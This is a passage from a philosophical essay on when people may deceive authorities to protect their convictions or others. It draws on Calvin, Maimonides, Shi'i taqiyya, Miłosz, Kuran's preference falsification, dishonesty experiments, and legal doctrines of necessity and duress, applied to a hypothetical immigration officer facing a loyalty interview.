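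He directed the pamphlet at people who went to Mass and claimed to be doing right. He left alone those who admitted that they were weak, hated what they were doing and asked God for mercy. He would consider something like an excuse from frightened believers, but he rejected any claim that their conduct was justified.

The Nicodemites reasonably asked why Calvin, if he was so brave, didn't come to France. They compared him to a captain who sends his soldiers into the breach and stays back himself. Calvin replied that the apostles had also urged courage on churches they had fled, and that he hoped to give his blood if the time came. He had left Paris in 1533 and was never put to that test.

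Balserak (2019), in *Geneva's Use of Lies, Deceit, and Simulation*, shows that Calvin and his colleague Theodore Beza deceived the French government for years to build up Protestant churches. They sent preachers across the border with false names and forged papers, some of them posing as merchants. Estimates of how many they sent between 1556 and 1562 range from 88 to more than 200. Calvin signed many of his letters to France "Charles d'Espeville". In January 1561 the young King Charles IX complained about the preachers. Calvin drafted Geneva's reply, in which the city declared before God that it had never tried to send anyone into France.

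Calvin's principles did not allow this. He distinguished dissimulation (hiding what is in one's heart) from simulation (feigning something false), and held that simulation is always as bad as lying. He also rejected lies told for a good purpose. Balserak concludes that by its own standards Geneva's mission was as dishonest as the Nicodemites. He adds that Calvin told French congregations to meet secretly in private houses while telling the Nicodemites that God demands a public profession of faith.

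The secret meetings are the weakest part of this charge, since people who worship behind closed doors are not pretending to be Catholics. The letter to the king is much harder to defend. Calvin might have said that he lied about what Geneva was doing but never about his beliefs, which all of Europe knew. That difference is real, but it doesn't fit his rule about lying. He probably did not lie for himself, because he was safe in Geneva and the preachers were not. A census at the start of 1562 counted 2,150 Protestant churches in France, which answered his question about ten people in a village, though forged papers had helped the churches grow along with plain preaching.

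### Forced converts in Morocco

Jewish law has generally required a believer to die rather than commit idolatry, murder or certain sexual offences, and the requirement covers more commandments in times of religious persecution. In the middle of the twelfth century the Almohads, a Berber dynasty that had conquered Morocco and southern Spain, stopped tolerating Jews and forced many of them to profess Islam. A rabbi living outside Almohad rule ruled that anyone who recited the Muslim declaration of faith had left Judaism, even if he kept every commandment at home, and that his secret prayers only added to his sin.

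Moses Maimonides, the philosopher and jurist, was then a young man living in Fez. He wrote an angry reply, known as the *Epistle on Martyrdom* (translated by Abraham Halkin in *Crisis and Leadership*, 1985). He praised those who had died, but told anyone who asked for advice to say the words and live. He argued that this persecution differed from earlier ones because the rulers demanded only speech. They did not force Jews to do anything the commandments forbade, and they knew that the converts did not mean what they said.

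An official who knows that a declaration is insincere and accepts it anyway has obtained obedience, but he has not been deceived. The immigration officer's lie at her loyalty interview, however, works only if the ministry believes it. Maimonides's argument also depends on what the persecutor demands. Maimonides did not regard Islam as idolatry, whereas Calvin thought that a Protestant at Mass was worshipping an idol. Their disagreement over hiding one's faith may therefore be smaller than it looks.

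The false declaration saved the convert's own life, but much of the letter is about the community. Maimonides warned that people who hear that their secret prayers are worthless will stop praying, and that their children will then grow up without Judaism. He wanted his readers to keep whatever commandments they could and not to drive away Jews who had broken the Sabbath. The historian Haym Soloveitchik argued in 1980 that some of the letter's legal reasoning is so weak that Maimonides must have been writing mainly to keep frightened people attached to their religion. David Hartman, who wrote the commentary in Halkin's volume, took the legal argument more seriously.

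Maimonides's permission lasted only until a convert could leave for a country where he could practise openly. The convert had to go as soon as he could, and attachment to a home or property was no reason to delay. Maimonides particularly scorned people who planned to wait in Morocco for the Messiah. He and his family left in about 1165. A Muslim biographer says that Maimonides had himself outwardly professed Islam, though historians still disagree about it. If he had, he was also judging his own case, though unusually strictly. The demand to emigrate resembles the objection that the officer could resign, since needing to lie at the interview doesn't make it necessary to keep up the lie for years.

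### Concealment in Shi'i law

Shi'i Muslims believe leadership of the Muslim community passed from the Prophet to his cousin Ali and then to a line of Ali's descendants, the Imams. Holding this belief could lead to prison or death under rulers who saw it as a threat. Shi'i jurists developed detailed rules for *taqiyya*, the concealment of belief under threat. *Taqiyya* could include praying as the majority did, professing the majority's opinions or swearing a false oath.

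The basic permission comes from the Qur'an and is not unique to Shi'is. Chapter 16 condemns those who abandon their faith, but exempts anyone who does so under compulsion while his heart remains at peace in the faith. Commentators connect the verse with Ammar ibn Yasir, an early Muslim whom the Meccans tortured until he spoke against the Prophet. The Prophet asked what he had found in his heart, and told him to say the same again if they tortured him again. Inward faith is sufficient in this case, as the Priscillianists had maintained.

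Shi'i teaching went further and often made concealment a duty, partly because one person's candour could expose everyone else. *Al-Kafi*, the great tenth-century collection of the Imams' sayings, compares a follower who reveals the Imams' secrets to someone who deliberately kills them. If a man declares his faith in the marketplace and the governor's men then go looking for his friends, he has won a martyr's honour by endangering them. The neighbour who kept up the pretence has acted less selfishly, though his motives are the ones people would usually suspect. Other sayings explicitly allow deception for a fellow believer's sake, including a false oath to save his life or even his property.

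Ali ibn Yaqtin, as tradition describes him, also closely resembles the officer who lies so that she can keep deciding appeals. He was a Shi'i who held high office under the caliph Harun al-Rashid. He wanted to resign, but the Imam of the time, Musa al-Kazim, told him to stay, saying that God protects his friends through such men. According to one report, he collected taxes from Shi'is in public and returned the money to them in secret.

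Sharif al-Murtada, a leading Shi'i theologian in Baghdad, gave the general rule in a short treatise of 1025, which Wilferd Madelung edited and translated in 1980. A believer must accept office under an illegitimate ruler if he has good reason to think that he can use it to uphold what is right, and that nobody would do so otherwise. The second condition is harder for the officer to meet, because a decent successor might also uphold what is right.

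The permission to conceal one's faith does not extend to killing. According to a saying attributed to the fifth Imam, Muhammad al-Baqir, God instituted concealment only to save lives, so it cannot justify taking one. A Shi'i may curse Ali to save his own life, but he may not kill an innocent person to prove that he is not a Shi'i. Hale, Rava and the judges in *Howe* set the same limit for people who kill under threat, but the Imam's reason was the purpose of concealment.

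That reason does not quite settle the case of a man who will die if he refuses to kill, because one life will be lost either way. Abu al-Qasim al-Khoei, one of the most influential Shi'i jurists of the twentieth century, therefore doubted the majority view. He thought such a killer might escape retaliation but would owe blood money to the victim's family. Most jurists have kept the stricter rule.

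Some also forbade concealment when it would ruin the religion it was meant to preserve. In 1963 Ruhollah Khomeini, later the leader of Iran's revolution, declared *taqiyya* forbidden because he thought the Shah's government was attacking the foundations of Islam. He saw this threat to the community as a reason to speak. A duty to hide for the sake of other believers can therefore become a duty to speak out for their sake when silence would harm them more than exposure.

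### The pleasure of pretending

The Polish poet Czesław Miłosz served his country's communist government as a diplomat before he defected in 1951. Two years later he published *The Captive Mind*, a study of how intellectuals in Eastern Europe had adapted to Stalinism. Many pretended to hold the approved opinions because they could lose their posts, their readers or their freedom for dissenting. Miłosz called this pretence Ketman, a word for concealment that he found in a nineteenth-century book on Persia by the French diplomat Arthur de Gobineau.

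Miłosz described several varieties of Ketman. A scientist who practises professional Ketman gives conference papers full of Party phrases, then returns to his laboratory to do honest research, the only thing he considers important. Another man fills his flat with beautiful old things because everything outside it is ugly. Both use pretence to protect an inner life. The scientist can also argue that his discoveries will benefit people long after everyone has forgotten the phrases.

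But Miłosz also thought that pretenders enjoy the pretence. Gobineau had written that the man who practises Ketman feels superior to everyone he deceives, even a king. In Warsaw the pleasure was subtler, because a person could define himself by what he secretly opposed. If the pressure ever disappeared, he might discover that he had little to say. Miłosz wrote that after years of playing a part, people can no longer tell their real selves from it, and they talk in slogans even to their closest friends. The officer who lies to keep her convictions should worry about this, because pretending for long enough might change them just as the retraining course would.

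Gobineau is a poor guide to Shi'i law, whose jurists wrote about danger and duty, not the thrill of deceiving officials. Miłosz drew his evidence largely from writers he had known. Gustaw Herling-Grudziński, a Polish novelist who had survived a Soviet labour camp, thought Miłosz's theory was too flattering to them, since ordinary fear and ambition explained their behaviour well enough, and Calvin would have agreed. Even so, Miłosz identified a motive that the older disputes mostly missed, which is that a man who first hides his convictions from fear, or to help his neighbours, may keep hiding them because he likes the person he becomes when he does.

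### Ten officers who each feel alone

So far the concealer has at worst failed to help other believers. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, identified a way in which she harms them. He called it preference falsification: people who dislike their government hide the fact while the opposition looks weak, and it looks weak because they hide. He developed the idea in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The mechanism has five steps:

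1. Each person has a private opinion and a public one, and can make them differ.
2. Speaking honestly brings punishment, but the risk to each speaker falls as more people speak.
3. Hiding an opinion is also unpleasant, and more so for some people than for others.
4. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must already be speaking before she will join them.
5. Nobody can see anyone else's threshold, so each person judges the strength of the opposition by the few who speak.

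In a hypothetical office, ten immigration officers all secretly believe in giving applicants the benefit of the doubt. The expected punishment for saying so is 10 units if nobody else has spoken, and falls by 1 for each colleague who has. The discomfort of hiding is 10 units for the first officer, 9 for the second, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. An officer speaks as soon as the punishment is no greater than the discomfort. The first speaks at once, which lowers the punishment enough for the second to speak. This lowers it enough for the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

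Now suppose the second officer finds it slightly easier to lie, so her discomfort is 8 instead of 9. She then needs two colleagues to speak before she does, so when the first officer speaks, nobody follows.

Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a study page on Kuran's work, calls such a list of thresholds in ascending order a threshold sequence. Three versions are worth comparing:

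| What changes | Threshold sequence | Officers who speak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| The second officer finds hiding 1 unit easier | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Everyone finds hiding 1 unit easier | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |

All ten officers hold the same conviction in every row, but in the second row each of the nine who keep quiet sees only one dissenter and may conclude that almost everyone supports the ministry. The second officer's lie protects her. It also hides an ally from the eight other quiet officers, who needed to see her, though she does not intend this and may never learn of it.

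The third row applies to Miłosz's account of Ketman. If Ketman makes pretence a little more comfortable for everybody, nobody speaks at all. In Kuran's model, the distress of living a lie starts an opposition, so a person who learns to bear it easily does her fellow dissenters a disservice. The distress therefore matters to other people, even though it seems purely private and was the most self-regarding part of the officer's plea.

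*Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the revolutions of 1989, applies this to Eastern Europe. He argued that people there, by hiding their hostility to communism, misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful revolt and made governments they despised look invincible. When some of them lost their fear, opposition could grow explosively. In Leipzig about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, and within two weeks the crowd was several times larger.

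The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one. Nobody can observe the thresholds in advance, and once a regime has fallen, it is always possible to suppose a sequence that would have brought it down. Kuran accepted this and used it to explain why revolutions surprise people. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to examine which conditions make such cascades more or less likely. One obvious condition is that people can see each other speak. If the ministry interviews officers in private and removes each honest one before her colleagues hear of it, her honesty lowers nobody's risk and leaves one fewer officer to speak later. Hiding her convictions would at least keep her available to do so.

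The officers could also hide from the ministry without hiding from one another. In the second row of the table, the first three officers would only have to meet and agree to speak at the same time. Each would then have two colleagues speaking with her, which is all any of them needs, and the other seven would follow. In the third row no such agreement would work, because any group would include someone who needed one more colleague than the group could provide. Most of the religious communities kept this option open. The Priscillianists owed the truth to their neighbours, and Calvin's congregations met in private houses. An authority that wants dissenters to feel alone therefore has good reason to send spies among them, since people who suspect one another will lie to their friends as carefully as to the interviewer.

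## Telling a protective motive from a self-serving one

An officer who hides her convictions may be waiting for colleagues to join her, or she may just want to keep her job. In version C she probably has several motives. She wants applicants to get a fair decision, but she also wants to stay the person she is, and she may like her office and her salary. She might not know which of these alone would have been enough to make her lie.

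Nobody can observe her motives directly. We can ask how she would act if the situation were slightly different, and three tests of this kind are useful:

- The swap test: would she deceive the ministry as readily to keep a colleague's identical values in place?
- The successor test: would she still deceive it if someone else would protect the same people equally well?
- The cost test: would she deceive it at a heavy loss to herself?

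### A colleague with the same convictions

Suppose the ministry asks the officer about a colleague, Tomas. He shares her view of the benefit of the doubt, he decides as many appeals as she does, and the retraining course would change his mind as surely as hers. An honest answer would send him on it. If she cares about the applicants, she should be as willing to lie about his views as about her own, because as many people depend on him as on her. An officer in version C who lies about her own views but would answer honestly about his is probably protecting something of her own, such as her post or her integrity.

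In version B, Tomas has lost his cases too. If she would still lie for him, she is not thinking only of herself, but she isn't protecting refugees either, since neither she nor Tomas can help them now. She might believe that the ministry has no business changing anybody's convictions. If she would lie only for herself, her reason is agent-specific in Horder's sense, because it gives nobody else a reason to do the same.

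The swap test can mislead us if she knows her own mind better than Tomas's. She has watched herself decide appeals for years, but she has only his word that he decides them the same way. She may also think that he should choose for himself between lying and refusing openly. So she could decline to lie about him even if she lies about herself for the applicants' sake. The test can mislead us in the opposite direction if she is in love with Tomas, because she would then lie for him at once for reasons unrelated to the applicants.

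### A successor who is just as good

In version C, the officer wrongly refuses 10 people a year, and her likely successor would wrongly refuse 12. Suppose a better candidate turns up, who would also wrongly refuse only 10 and whom the ministry does not suspect. The officer could then resign without making any applicant worse off. If she would still lie to stay, protecting applicants cannot be her whole reason.

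In version B, the ministry has in effect already run this test by giving the officer's appeals to somebody else. If she would lie in that version, she must have a motive that doesn't depend on the applicants, and she would presumably have the same motive in version C.

It does not follow that this motive explains her lie in version C. Suppose a lifeguard loves rough water and swims every stormy day. One stormy day she sees a child drowning and swims out to him. She would have gone in anyway, but that is no reason to think she wasn't trying to save the child. When either of two motives would be enough to make someone act, removing one does not change what she does, even if it was the one she acted on.

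The successor test is also too easy to pass for an officer who is sick of her job. She would gladly hand it to a good successor, but that is little evidence of how much she cares for the applicants. An officer who wants to stay may never meet a candidate she considers good enough, since she is again judging a matter in which she has a stake.

### A lie that leaves her worse off

For the cost test, the liar has to lose something even if the lie succeeds. Everyone who lies to a ministry risks punishment, but most expect to get away with it. Suppose that officers who pass the interview must move to a remote border post on half pay, while those who take the course stay in the capital on full pay. If the officer in version C would still lie, she isn't doing it for comfort or money.

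She might still be doing it for herself. In version B, an officer could accept half pay to keep convictions that no longer help anyone, and believers have given up far more to keep their faith. The cost test distinguishes conviction from convenience well, but it cannot show whether she wants to protect refugees or her own integrity. Even a self-indulgent person, in Williams's sense, might give up a good deal to go on admiring herself.

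Some people with protective motives will fail this test. If the officer has a sick child she cannot support on half pay, she will take the course. She might have lied entirely for the applicants' sake at full pay, but she puts her child first when her pay is halved. Most people who give to charity would stop if giving meant losing their house, and we don't infer from this that they give selfishly.

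An officer in version C who would lie for Tomas, leave if a good successor appeared and accept half pay has a strong claim to be protecting the applicants. But we have only her word for what she would do, and she has already lied at one interview. Her past actions are better evidence, for example if she covered for a colleague she dislikes or turned down a promotion that would have taken her away from appeals. Gerstein could name the people he had told about Belzec, which he did at the risk of his life and for no benefit to himself.

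### How people judge a kind lie

Experimenters, unlike courts, can change who gains from a lie while keeping the rest of the situation the same. Levine and Schweitzer (2014) used this method in *Are liars ethical* to study how people judge liars. Their participants learned about a "sender" who knew that a randomly chosen number was 4 and had to report it to a "receiver". The receiver then picked a number, usually the one the sender had reported. If the receiver picked correctly, the sender got $2 and the receiver nothing. If the receiver picked wrongly, the sender got $1.75 and the receiver $1. A sender could therefore give up 25 cents to help the receiver, but only by lying.

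In the first experiment, 196 people rated the sender's moral character on a scale from 1 to 7. Senders who lied averaged 5.03, and those who told the truth averaged 4.30.

The second experiment, with 211 people, included senders for whom lying was the selfish choice. A computer also sometimes replaced the sender's message with the opposite one, so that neither altruistic nor selfish lies always had their intended effect. Participants again rated altruistic liars above selfish truth-tellers (4.80 versus 4.31), and selfish lies were the only choices they rated as immoral. The ratings did not depend on whether the sender's plan had worked.

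The third experiment, with 269 people online, separated the receiver's gain from the sender's loss. When a lie helped the receiver, liars scored 4.88 and truth-tellers 3.90. When it helped nobody, liars scored 3.62 and truth-tellers 4.64. Whether the sender lost anything by lying did not matter.

So these participants did not use the cost test, though 25 cents is a poor stand-in for a career. Two other differences from the officer's case matter more. The sender deceived the same person who benefited, whereas the officer deceives the ministry to help somebody else. The participants could also read the sender's motive off a list of payments, which we can't do with the officer.

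### Whether helping someone makes lying easier

Other researchers have measured how often people actually lie. In the second of four experiments in Wiltermuth (2011), *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, about 260 people earned money by unscrambling a list of words in order. The third jumble spelled only "taguan", a kind of flying squirrel, and none of thirty people solved it in a trial run. Anyone who claimed to have solved it was almost certainly lying, and the claim let them collect money for the easier words that followed. Some people earned money only for themselves, some only for a stranger, and some for themselves and another person equally.

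In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people in Germany roll dice in private for 20 rounds. The first player reported a number, and the second player saw it before rolling and reporting. If the reports matched, each player earned that number in euros. Honest pairs would match about 3.3 times on average. In another version, the second player got one euro whatever happened, so a false match benefited only the first player. Each version had 20 pairs, and another 36 people played both parts alone.

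The two experiments had a similar pattern:

| Who gained from the lie | People who claimed to have solved the impossible jumble | Average matches reported in 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The liar | 22% at $2 a word, 27% at $1 a word | 11.0 |
| The liar and a friend | 43% | Not tested |
| The liar and a stranger | 37% | 16.3 |
| A stranger | 16% | 8.3 |

People lied most when they could help both themselves and someone else. They lied least when only a stranger would benefit, but even then the second players in the dice game reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would.

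Wiltermuth thinks that helping another person makes it easier to justify a lie one already wants to tell. His participants said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than give it to a friend, but they cheated more when the friend got it. They also rated cheating as slightly less unethical when someone else shared the money. If he is right, we should be suspicious of the officer's motive in version C. She might have wanted to lie for the sake of her post, and helping the applicants might only have made her comfortable doing it.

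His results also allow a kinder reading. Doubling people's own pay did not make them cheat more, so perhaps they were satisfied with one dollar for themselves, and a dollar for somebody else gave them a genuine further reason to cheat. Similarly, the officer might be unwilling to lie for her post alone or for the applicants alone, but willing to lie for both together.

The evidence that people cheat more when a stranger shares the gain is also fragile. In the article's text, 37% of people cheated in that case and 21% cheated when they alone would earn $2 a word, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The article's table gives 22% instead of 21%, which is one more person, and at that figure the difference would miss the usual threshold for significance.

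### Replications and doubts

Weisel and Shalvi repeated their main comparison in Britain and got very similar results. Another team later repeated the version in which both players gained and found a smaller effect in the same direction.

*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) complicates this picture. In its experiment, which tested preregistered hypotheses, the chance to help a charity made people somewhat more dishonest, but the chance to earn money for a partner apparently did not. Every participant rolled second and believed their partner was at another university, but a computer supplied the partner's rolls. Half of the participants also chose a charity that would receive a small donation if they won. Without the charity, the typical participant reported 3 matches in 20 rounds, and the researchers detected no cheating,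 even though a false match would supposedly have earned money for the partner too. With the charity, the typical number rose to 4 or 5, depending on whether the computer's rolls looked honest.

In *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), Leib, Köbis and colleagues combined 123 variations of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. They included only tasks in which groups could profit by lying, so their analysis cannot show whether people lie more in groups than alone. Groups lied less when the money came from a charity or from other participants instead of the researchers' budget, most clearly in tasks where all members reported at the same time. Whether all members gained equally made no significant difference, although Weisel and Shalvi had thought equal gains were especially corrupting.

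The tasks differed a great deal. In the most common one, groups took about 33% of what they could have gained by lying, and in the next most common about 9%. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) criticised another meta-analysis of dishonesty, arguing that an average over such different experiments can be meaningless.

There is also reason to distrust the field as a whole. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 results from 99 articles and estimated that only about 38% of the statistically significant ones would hold up in exact repeats of the experiments. He stressed that this estimate cannot be used to judge any particular article.

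Wiltermuth's explanation draws on a 2008 paper by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, who argued that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves. In one of their experiments, people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Researchers repeated the experiment 25 times, with 5,786 people in total, and the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* found that the reminder did not reduce cheating. The theory could still be right, but this result undermines some of the best-known evidence for it.

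In 2021 a leading journal retracted a paper on honesty by Ariely, Francesca Gino and three colleagues after other researchers found signs of fabricated data, and journals have since retracted more of Gino's papers. Neither of them wrote any of the studies on kind lies and shared gains described here. Leib and colleagues did include a 65-participant experiment by Gino and Ariely in their overall averages, but not in their findings about what makes groups lie more or less, which used only studies for which they had the original data.

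All these experiments involve small sums of money. Nobody threatened the participants or questioned them about their beliefs from a position of authority, and none of them risked losing those beliefs by telling the truth. The experiments give some reason to think that a benefit to others can make a self-serving lie easier to tell, but we can't infer from them how often this happens when someone lies to protect refugees.

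### Whether her reason matters

Suppose a court could read the officer's mind and found that in version C she lied only because she liked her office. Her lie still saves 2 applicants a year from being wrongly refused by her successor. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that benefit justifies her lie, even if it would justify the same lie told for the applicants' sake.

Paul Robinson, an American criminal-law scholar, thinks that justification depends on what an act does, not on why the person did it. He discusses a thief who stole a bag from a beach in Tel Aviv in 1997, found a bomb in it and alerted the police. The theft probably saved lives, though the thief wanted only the bag's contents. On Robinson's view, taking the bag was justified, but the thief could still be guilty of attempted theft because he had set out to do something wrong.

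Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a philosophical argument for the same conclusion in "Self-Defense". She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb an enemy munitions factory when the explosion will also kill children nearby. She thought it would be absurd to answer that it depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs. He wants to know about the factory and the children, and looking into his own mind will not help. Similarly, a friend advising the officer on whether she may lie would ask about the applicants and the officer's successor.

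Suppose Tomas backs up the officer's story purely for the applicants' sake. If her selfish motive makes the lie wrong, he is helping her do wrong, even though his own reasons are good and the applicants benefit just as much.

Tamblyn's proposed defence to murder fits this approach. It would apply where several people are about to die together from the same cause and the only way to save any of them is to kill a particular one. As Tamblyn words it, the killer need not belong to the group or act for any particular reason. Tamblyn thinks it would be lawful to shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for an office tower. Read literally, his rule would also acquit a pilot who fired because his wife's lover was on board.

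Many people will find that hard to accept. John Gardner, a Scottish legal philosopher, held that a person is justified only if there was a good enough reason for what she did and she acted for that reason. The jealous pilot had an excellent reason to fire, but that wasn't why he fired. In 1850 English judges took a similar view of a constable named Dadson, who had shot a man running away with stolen wood. The law then allowed constables to shoot escaping felons, and the man's earlier convictions made him a felon, but Dadson didn't know about them. The judges upheld Dadson's conviction for the shooting.

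Dadson didn't know the facts that might have justified his act, but the officer knows about the applicants, even if she doesn't care about them. Requiring her to know the facts that justify her lie is a much weaker demand than requiring her to act because of them. The *Model Penal Code* makes only the weaker demand, since its choice-of-evils rule covers conduct that the actor "believes to be necessary" to avoid a harm, whatever else the actor wants.

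Section 34 of the German *Criminal Code*, as worded, requires more. It justifies someone who acts in order to avert the danger, and section 35 uses the same words for the excuse. German lawyers agree that she must at least know about the danger, but they disagree about whether she must also want to avert it. Those who require this purpose allow her to have others too. The officer in version C could therefore admit that she likes her office, provided she was also trying to protect the applicants. If someone averts a greater harm without knowing it, many German writers would punish her only for an attempt, much as Robinson would punish the thief.

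English law is clearest about duress, where the threat must have caused the crime. In a 1985 case, a man who had smuggled cocaine said he had acted because of death threats, money troubles and a threat to reveal his homosexuality. Only the death threats could support duress, but the Court of Appeal held that they did not have to be his sole reason. Textbook writers usually take this to mean that the defence fails if he would have been willing to smuggle without them. That test resembles the successor test and has the same weakness, because someone with two motives that were each enough on their own, like the lifeguard, would fail it.

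The English sources are less consistent on necessity. Stephen's definition covered someone who acted "only" to avoid the evil, which, read strictly, would exclude anyone with mixed motives. Brooke's restatement in *Re A* instead requires the act to be "needed" to avoid the evil, which depends on the facts rather than the person's purpose. The change made no difference to the surgeons, who were plainly trying to save Jodie, but it could matter a good deal to the officer.

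It makes sense to require the right motive for an excuse. Someone who seeks acquittal because nobody could fairly expect her to resist a threat has no case if the threat did not influence her. For a justification, the argument from facts seems stronger. The applicants are equally safe whatever the officer's motive, and although her selfishness is a reason to think less of her, it doesn't give us a reason to want them deported.

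A good motive cannot make up for missing facts, either. An officer in version B who sincerely believes her lie protects refugees may deserve some sympathy for the mistake, but she has not averted any harm to them.

Even someone who thinks that only the facts count should want to know why she lied, because many of the facts come from her. By her own estimate, her successor would wrongly refuse 12 people. If the number were 10, her lie would spare nobody. If she lied because she loves her office, she had a reason to settle on 12.

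## How the person protected changes the case for deceiving

In version B the officer can keep her convictions without lying. She can say what she thinks at the interview, refuse the course and resign. A deception is necessary only if no honest action would have averted the harm, so deception is not necessary here.

She may reply that resigning would harm her, since she would lose her salary and a career she is good at. That loss is real, but she would keep her convictions. Suppose that losing her convictions would be as bad for her as losing 100 units of something she values, and that resigning would be as bad as losing 30. If she could not lie, she would resign, because 30 is the smaller loss. The lie therefore spares her a loss of 30, and anyone weighing it against the ministry's interest in an honest answer should count 30 in her favour, not 100.

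By the same arithmetic, resigning stops being a real exit when it would be worse for her than taking the course. If her child needs medicine that she can afford only on an officer's salary, she might lose 200 by resigning. Without the lie she would then take the course, so the lie does save her convictions, and she can claim the full 100.

In version A, she lies because an honest answer would send her to prison. Prison would not change her convictions, so they would survive without the lie, just as George's survived his refusal of the weapons job.

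Her resignation does not help people who depend on her staying. Suppose a prison governor decides that men in the punishment cells should get no painkillers, and the prison doctor gives them painkillers anyway. At her annual review he asks whether she agrees with the policy. If she says no, he will replace her with a doctor who does. The prison inspectors support him. She can resign with a clear conscience, but the men would then go without painkillers, so only lying protects them. The officer in version C has a weaker case than the doctor, because her likely successor is nearly as lenient as she is.

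### An officer who cannot resign

In a changed version B, the ministry no longer accepts resignations. The course is residential, and guards keep everyone there until their opinions have changed. This takes a few months and almost always works. Officers who admit to the disloyal view must attend, and so must those who refuse to answer, because the interviewer treats silence as an admission. No court will hear a complaint. The officer still decides no appeals, so only she stands to lose anything.

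With no way out, she will lose her convictions whether she answers honestly or says nothing. Only a lie will save them, so deception has become necessary for a wholly self-regarding purpose. Rulers who only kill or imprison dissenters leave them a way to keep their beliefs. Augustine's martyrs could die with their faith intact, but she cannot, because her captors will send her home contented and in full agreement with them.

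Someone who shares Calhoun's view of integrity could object that the officer can still keep hers honestly. She can state her view at the interview, resist the course for as long as she can, and lose the conviction only by force. We don't accuse a man with dementia of betraying the beliefs he has forgotten. This is a good objection, but although people who never betray a conviction usually still have it, honest refusal would not let her keep hers. If integrity means living by the convictions one regards as central, she will have lived with integrity only until the spring, and she has to lie to continue after that.

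She could reasonably be honest and accept the risk if a judge would release her within a week, or if most people who resisted the course came out unchanged. If the ministry repeats the interview every year, she will have to keep up the pretence for the rest of her career, and, as Miłosz described, the pretending may change her anyway.

When the ministry prevents dissenters from resigning, it gives them a stronger reason to deceive it for the applicants' sake as well as their own. In version C, her lie spares only 2 applicants a year if she can resign, but all 20 if she cannot.

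German law produces an odd result here. A guarded residential course would take away the officer's freedom of movement, so she can ask for the excuse in section 35. If the ministry could change her mind in an afternoon at her own desk, she could not ask for the excuse, even though she would lose the same convictions. A court would therefore be excusing her for avoiding confinement rather than for keeping her convictions. She might also argue that a ministry that confines its staff without lawful authority is attacking them, which would let her plead self-defence.

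### What she may do and what she must do

A person may choose to accept a harm threatened against herself. If a man threatens to break a witness's arm unless she lies, she may tell the truth and accept the broken arm. Her friends may think her reckless, but she has wronged nobody, because the arm was hers. The officer with no exit may make the same choice about her convictions. Even if she is allowed to lie to keep them, she is also allowed to tell the truth and lose them. Self-regarding necessity can therefore at most permit deception.

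If the man threatens to break a stranger's arm instead, the witness who tells the truth gives up safety that belongs to someone else. An applicant in version C could release the officer, for example by asking her not to risk her post, but the officer cannot ask next year's applicants to release her because she does not yet know who they will be. So a person may have a duty to tell a permissible lie if it would save others from serious harm and require little sacrifice from her.

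That duty is easiest to defend when the liar already has some responsibility for the people in danger. The prison doctor is responsible for her patients, and the officer in version C for the appeals on her desk. A passer-by who happens to know the answer to an official's question has a weaker duty.

MacIntyre says that Samuel Johnson and several earlier writers thought an exception to a binding rule needs a higher rule that *requires* it, such as Johnson's duty not to betray a man to his murderer. This would leave no room for a lie that is merely permitted, so the officer in version B has no justification for lying, even when she has no exit, unless she owes it to somebody to keep her convictions. A believer who thinks she owes God her faith could meet that condition, but an officer with a view about evenly balanced evidence probably could not.

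Modern philosophers have discussed the same two questions, what we may do and what we must do, as problems for consequentialism, the theory that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes two main objections to this theory. Some critics say it permits too much, since it allows killing and lying whenever they produce slightly more good than the alternatives. Others say it demands too much, since it never lets people put their own lives ahead of a greater benefit to strangers.

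Samuel Scheffler answers the objection that consequentialism demands too much by permitting people to give their own interests extra weight. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (revised 1994), he calls this permission an agent-centred prerogative. It allows each of us to multiply our own losses by some number greater than one before comparing them with everyone else's.

Suppose an officer in version C can prevent 25 units of harm to applicants by lying, but if the lie succeeds she has to move to a remote border post, which harms her by 10 units. An impartial observer would tell her to lie. If she may count her own losses three times, her 10 units become 30, and she may refuse. If the lie would prevent 50 units of harm, she must tell it even with that extra weight. She may make the sacrifice in either case, because Scheffler allows people to favour themselves but does not require it.

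The permission can also make a lie permissible. Suppose that in version B with the exit closed, the officer's lie does 20 units of harm to the ministry and to people who rely on it, and saves her from 10. She should not lie if all losses count equally, but she may if her own loss is tripled to 30. Section 34 of the German code would not support tripling it, because it gives an interest no extra weight for being her own.

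Scheffler defended the permission by pointing to what he called the independence of the personal point of view. People care about their own projects far more than those projects matter to the world as a whole, and he thought a moral theory should reflect this. In *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, Shelly Kagan found this argument inadequate. He wanted an explanation that would also show why some sacrifices are compulsory and why the others are still admirable. Our natural tendency to favour ourselves is not enough to justify the permission either, because we also naturally favour people who look and talk like us, and few philosophers would want a moral theory to reflect that.

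A different objection concerns who is harmed by the permission. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* discusses an example from the philosopher David Sobel in which Joe could save Sally's life by giving her a kidney. A theory that requires him to donate is demanding for Joe, but one that lets him refuse is much more demanding for Sally, who dies. Similarly, an officer who declines to lie because she dislikes the border post is using a permission that will harm some applicant.

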